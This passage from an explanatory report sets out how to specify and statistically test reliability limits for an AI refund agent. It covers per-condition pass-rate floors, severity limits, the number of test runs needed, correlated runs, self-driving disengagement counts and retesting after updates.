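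| Severity | A payment to the wrong person in at most 0.1% of all runs |
| Handovers | At most 5% of valid requests passed to staff |
| Confidence | 95% for each limit |
| Validity | Until the model, instructions, tools or reference documents change |

A violation can occur in how the agent works as well as in the result, so a correct refund made without an identity check counts as a violation. Testers therefore need a record of the whole run. In their comment to NIST, the Princeton University researchers report that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations in the simulated airline. They found these violations by checking full transcripts against a list of rules, and argue that final accuracy scores alone would not have revealed them.

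The floor applies to each condition because a high average can include a very poor result. An agent that complies on 99 per cent of runs in nine conditions and 59 per cent in the tenth averages 95 per cent. If the tenth condition is Portuguese, a requirement of 95 per cent on average accepts an agent that breaks a rule for about four in ten Portuguese-speaking customers. Weighting the conditions by how often they occur makes this worse for small groups. If only 1 per cent of requests are in Portuguese, the same agent's overall rate is 98.6 per cent.

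A pass-rate floor applies only to the conditions listed. An agent may handle typing errors and tool faults separately but fail when they occur together, so common combinations need their own entries. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and testing all of them would rarely be practical.

The limit on repeated use sets a minimum for pass^5, the probability that the system complies on all five of five attempts. At the pass-rate floor of 0.99, pass^5 is between 0.951 and 0.99, so a pass^5 threshold of 0.95 would add nothing to the floor, and a threshold of 0.99 would make the floor redundant. With a threshold of 0.98, a system could meet either limit and fail the other, so both are needed.

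### Low variance cannot replace the floor

Suppose the shop limited the variance of compliance to 0.01 instead of setting a floor. An agent that complies on 99 per cent of runs has a variance of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 and passes, but so does an agent that complies on only 1 per cent. An agent that reveals a customer's address in every run has zero variance and a perfect score for outcome consistency.

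Once the minimum pass rate is set, the variance limit adds nothing. A limit on variation is still useful for quantities that a pass/fail score leaves out, such as running time or the amount paid on identical claims.

### Limiting severity

Rabanser and colleagues measure safety in two parts. One is compliance, the share of runs without a violation. The other is severity among the runs that do violate a rule. A language model acting as judge rates each violation, and the run gets the weight of its worst one: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Their safety score is

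1 − P(violation) × average weight of violating runs.

They keep this score out of their composite because an average would hide, for example, the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time but causes catastrophic harm in the other 1 per cent. They would address any deterioration in safety with hard constraints instead.

The arithmetic supports them. That agent's safety score is 0.99. If safety and predictability each made up a quarter of the overall score, the catastrophic 1 per cent would lower the total by only 0.0025, and a 0.01 improvement in predictability would cancel that out.

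But the safety score has a similar weakness. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4 per cent of runs also scores 0.99, because 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01. Few shops would consider four trivial errors as bad as one payment to a stranger. The severity scale also stops at 1, so deleting a whole customer database could count no more than any other high-severity violation.

Limiting the average severity of violations would be worse still. Suppose an agent commits one high-severity violation in 1,000 runs, so its violations have an average weight of 1. If it also commits three low-severity violations, the average drops to 0.44, although the agent is less safe. The shop's requirement therefore limits severe violations as a share of all runs.

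Pan and colleagues note that the severity of agent failures is often heavy-tailed, with most failures benign and a few catastrophic. An average from a few hundred runs will usually miss the worst cases. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends learning from the industrial standard IEC 61508, which sets the permitted probability of a failure according to its consequences. The shop's table does this on a small scale, setting the limit for payments to the wrong person at a tenth of the limit for violations in general.

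An easier way to limit severity is to restrict what the agent can do. Pan and colleagues recommend passing every consequential action through a separate control that the agent cannot disable. If this control blocks every refund above 200 dollars, the shop can't lose more than that on a single refund, whatever the agent's pass rate. A program that compares two numbers is also much easier to verify than a language model. But it can't check whether a payment of 150 dollars is going to the right person, so the shop still needs the limit on wrong payees.

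### Choosing the required rate

The required pass rate should depend on how much harm the owner can accept. If an agent makes 20,000 refunds a year, a failure limit of 0.1 per cent allows up to 20 payments to the wrong person. If staff must approve every payment and they catch nine in ten of these mistakes, only two go through. Without staff approval, the limit would have to be 0.01 per cent to achieve the same result.

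The Princeton University researchers draw this distinction between augmentation, where a person reviews the agent's output before it takes effect, and automation, where nobody does. They recommend setting thresholds by context, with stricter ones for a chatbot that handles money than for an internal research assistant. The calculation depends on how many mistakes staff catch, which the shop should measure. A reviewer who has approved 500 correct refunds in a row may not read the next one closely.

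The required rate also determines which tasks an agent can take on. Suppose an agent breaks no rule on 99 per cent of its steps, and violations on different steps are independent. The probability that a task of n steps has no violations is 0.99ⁿ.

| Required probability of no violation | Longest task that meets it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 68 steps |
| 80% | 22 steps |
| 95% | 5 steps |
| 99% | 1 step |

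All four rows describe the same agent. Reporting the 50 per cent figure makes it look three times as capable as reporting the 80 per cent figure, and neither figure helps a shop that requires 99 per cent. Real mistakes are not independent, so the lengths would differ in practice, but a result for one success rate still does not show what the agent can do at a much stricter one.

### How many runs a test needs

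If an agent complies with probability p on each of n independent runs, it complies on all of them with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.99 and n = 299, this is just under 0.05, so an agent below the required 99 per cent would pass all 299 runs less than 5 per cent of the time. A tester who observes no violations in 299 runs can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the agent complies at least 99 per cent of the time. For a required rate p and the same confidence, n must be at least ln 0.05/ln p, which is close to 3/(1 − p) when p is near 1.

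| Required rate | Runs needed, all without a violation |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

Each additional nine in the required pass rate multiplies the testing needed by ten. Showing a rate of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours this way would take about 3 billion hours, so no manufacturer could do so by testing alone.

The Chinese standard compares the measured rate directly with the threshold. With 1,000 independent questions, a model whose true rate is 89 per cent reaches 90 per cent about one time in six. The refusal test is less precise because its minimum sample is 300 questions. At that size, a model that refuses 93 per cent of what it should will reach 95 per cent about one time in ten. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is at least 95 per cent, an assessor using 300 questions could accept at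 most 8 wrong answers, a measured rate of 97.3 per cent.

A test that allows no violations rejects many agents that qualify. An agent that complies 99.9 per cent of the time has a tenth of the permitted violation rate, but only a 74 per cent chance of completing 299 runs without a violation. A longer test that allows a few violations gives the same protection against unsafe agents and rejects fewer that qualify.

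| Violations allowed | Runs needed to show 99% | Chance that a 99.9% agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

Allowing a few violations in a longer test matters more when there are ten conditions. If the agent must complete 299 runs without a violation in each condition, an agent that avoids violations in 99.9 per cent of runs has only a 5 per cent chance of passing all ten. With 628 runs and up to two violations allowed in each condition, its chance rises to 77 per cent, but the test takes 6,280 runs in total. The protection against bad agents is no weaker, because an agent that falls short in even one condition still has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing that condition.

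The tester has to set the number of runs and the permitted violations beforehand. An agent with a true rate of just under 99 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing the test once, but a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Similarly, if a developer changes the instructions after a failure, a fair second attempt needs new tasks, because the new instructions may improve the agent's performance only on the original ones.

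Grading errors also affect the count. If the judge misses one violation in five, a true violation rate of 1 per cent appears as 0.8 per cent, and the test needs 373 runs instead of 299. False alarms are a bigger problem, because if the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of runs, even an agent with no violations would fail the 299-run test 95 per cent of the time. A person should therefore check every flagged run.

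### When runs are not independent

Running 200 tasks five times each produces 1,000 results, but a task that succeeds once is likely to succeed again. For M tasks with R runs each, the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise average is

MR/(1 + (R − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. With ρ = 0.8, the 1,000 results are worth 1,000/4.2, or about 238 independent runs. The four extra runs of each task add the equivalent of 38 runs to the 200 that the tester would have had anyway. Even with unlimited reruns, the total could not exceed 200/0.8 = 250.

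If no run contains a violation, the tester can't estimate ρ, because the results don't vary. The cautious choice is to assume that ρ is 1 and count each task once. Two hundred tasks without a violation support a claim of 98.5 per cent compliance, whereas counting all 1,000 runs as independent would give 99.7 per cent.

Testers still need the reruns to verify the limit on repeated use. They can count each task as one trial that passes only if all five of its runs comply. If 149 tasks produce no violation in any run, the same formula gives a lower bound of 0.98 on pass^5. Correlation among the five runs does not invalidate this bound, because the tester never counts them separately.

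Results on different tasks can be correlated too. If a tester generates 1,000 requests from 50 templates, 20 from each, and the correlation within a template is 0.3, the requests provide only as much information as about 149 independent ones. Testing the same 300 tasks in all ten conditions is enough to judge each condition separately. But it doesn't provide the 2,995 independent runs needed for the shop's limit on payments to the wrong person, because a task that doesn't cause confusion about the payee in one wording probably won't in another.

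Pan and colleagues suggest concentrating tests where failures are likely, as engineers do when they test equipment under exaggerated stress. This can greatly reduce the number of runs needed if the tester knows how often those conditions occur. Suppose the agent can pay the wrong person only when two customers have the same name, which happens in 2 per cent of requests. Limiting wrong payments to 0.1 per cent of all requests then means limiting them to 5 per cent of same-name requests. Showing this takes 59 independent runs instead of 2,995. The saving depends on the assumption that nothing else leads to a wrong payment, which the shop should check with some ordinary requests.

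### Counting failures in use

After release, a company can count violations among real requests, but these requests are no more independent of one another than test runs are. Pan and colleagues show the effect of this dependence with data on self-driving cars. Companies that test such cars on public roads in California report the miles they drive and each disengagement, which is an exit from autonomous mode. The data cover 479 disengagements at four companies from December 2017 to November 2019.

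The number of disengagements is misleading without the distance driven. Waymo had the most disengagements, 224 compared with Zoox's 58, but it drove so much further that its rate per mile was about a seventh of Zoox's.

To look for improvement, Pan and colleagues model a company's expected number of disengagements in month t as

miles driven in month t × exp(α + βt).

A negative β means the rate per mile is falling. For small values, β is roughly the proportional change per month, so −0.021 means a fall of about 2 per cent a month. The usual model for such counts, the Poisson distribution, assumes that disengagements occur independently at the expected rate, which makes the variance of each month's count equal to its mean.

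Pan and colleagues test that assumption by squaring the difference between each month's observed and expected counts, dividing by the expected count, and adding up the results. They then divide the sum by the number of months minus the number of fitted parameters. The result, φ, is close to 1 if the Poisson assumption holds. If φ is larger, the counts vary more than the model predicts, which is called *overdispersion*, and the standard error of β must be multiplied by √φ.

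| Company | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | β | φ | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.083 | −0.021 | 2.03 | 0.016 |
| Cruise | 0.120 | −0.072 | 1.09 | 0.012 |
| Pony AI | 0.225 | −0.146 | 2.99 | 0.042 |
| Zoox | 0.593 | +0.008 | 1.12 | 0.023 |

Before the correction, Waymo's standard error was 0.011, which put β 1.9 standard errors below zero, close to the 1.96 that researchers usually require before they call a trend real. The correction multiplies the standard error by √2.03, or 1.42, and leaves β 1.3 standard errors below zero. The 95 per cent interval for β runs from −0.052 to 0.010, which is compatible with anything from a 70 per cent fall in the rate between the first and last months to a 27 per cent rise. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should keep monitoring rather than report progress. The trends for Cruise and Pony AI remain clear after the correction.

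The correction allows for extra variation without explaining it. Pan and colleagues say the variation may arise because disengagements cluster in certain months, the fleet changed, or the cars drove different routes. Waymo had the lowest failure rate of the four companies, yet its monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. Assuming it reported in all 24 months, this is roughly what one would expect if its underlying rate typically varied by a third around the trend. A limit on the average rate over two years would not reveal such variation, so an owner who cares about bad months would need a limit for each month.

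Disengagements are also only a proxy for danger, since they exclude hazardous driving in which nobody took over. Counting complaints about the refund agent has a similar problem, because customers who receive too much money seldom complain. Checking a random sample of completed refunds would give the shop a better count.

Pan and colleagues find that the records needed for this analysis are still missing for AI agents. Incident registries describe failures but don't count the tasks or tool calls that succeeded, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. A company can avoid this problem by logging every task, along with the model and tool versions used.

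### When a change voids the evidence

A test result holds only for the configuration tested, so any change to the model, instructions or tools requires new tests. Pan and colleagues also call for new tests when the documents that the agent consults change. Both Chinese documents require providers to have a procedure for reassessing safety after "important" updates, but neither defines "important". A shop's requirement should be more specific, because otherwise the supplier would decide which updates are important.

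The effects of a change are easier to identify for tools than for models. If the shop replaces its address database, the tasks that look up addresses need retesting. A new model or a new sentence in the instructions can alter the agent's behaviour on any task, so it is safest to repeat the whole test. The Princeton University researchers found that newer models are not always more reliable, so a pass by the previous version is weak evidence that the next version will pass.

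They also recommend retesting at regular intervals, since providers update their models often. A short test can check for changes between full ones. If an update lowers compliance from 99.9 to 99 per cent, 299 independent runs will produce at least one violation 95 per cent of the time. If it lowers compliance only to 99.7 per cent, the chance falls to 59 per cent. Even when nothing has changed, the runs will produce at least one violation 26 per cent of the time, so a single violation should lead to a longer test rather than an immediate withdrawal.

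Agents that learn from their work are harder to keep within tested limits. Pan and colleagues would treat every change that such a system retains as a new version, test it independently and have a person confirm the consequential changes. This is practical for occasional updates, but an agent that saves notes after every customer would change too often for each version to be tested. The shop could restore the agent's memory to the tested state before each request, which would keep the test evidence valid but lose whatever the agent has learned. Or it could treat accumulated memory as another condition and test the agent with many different sets of notes.
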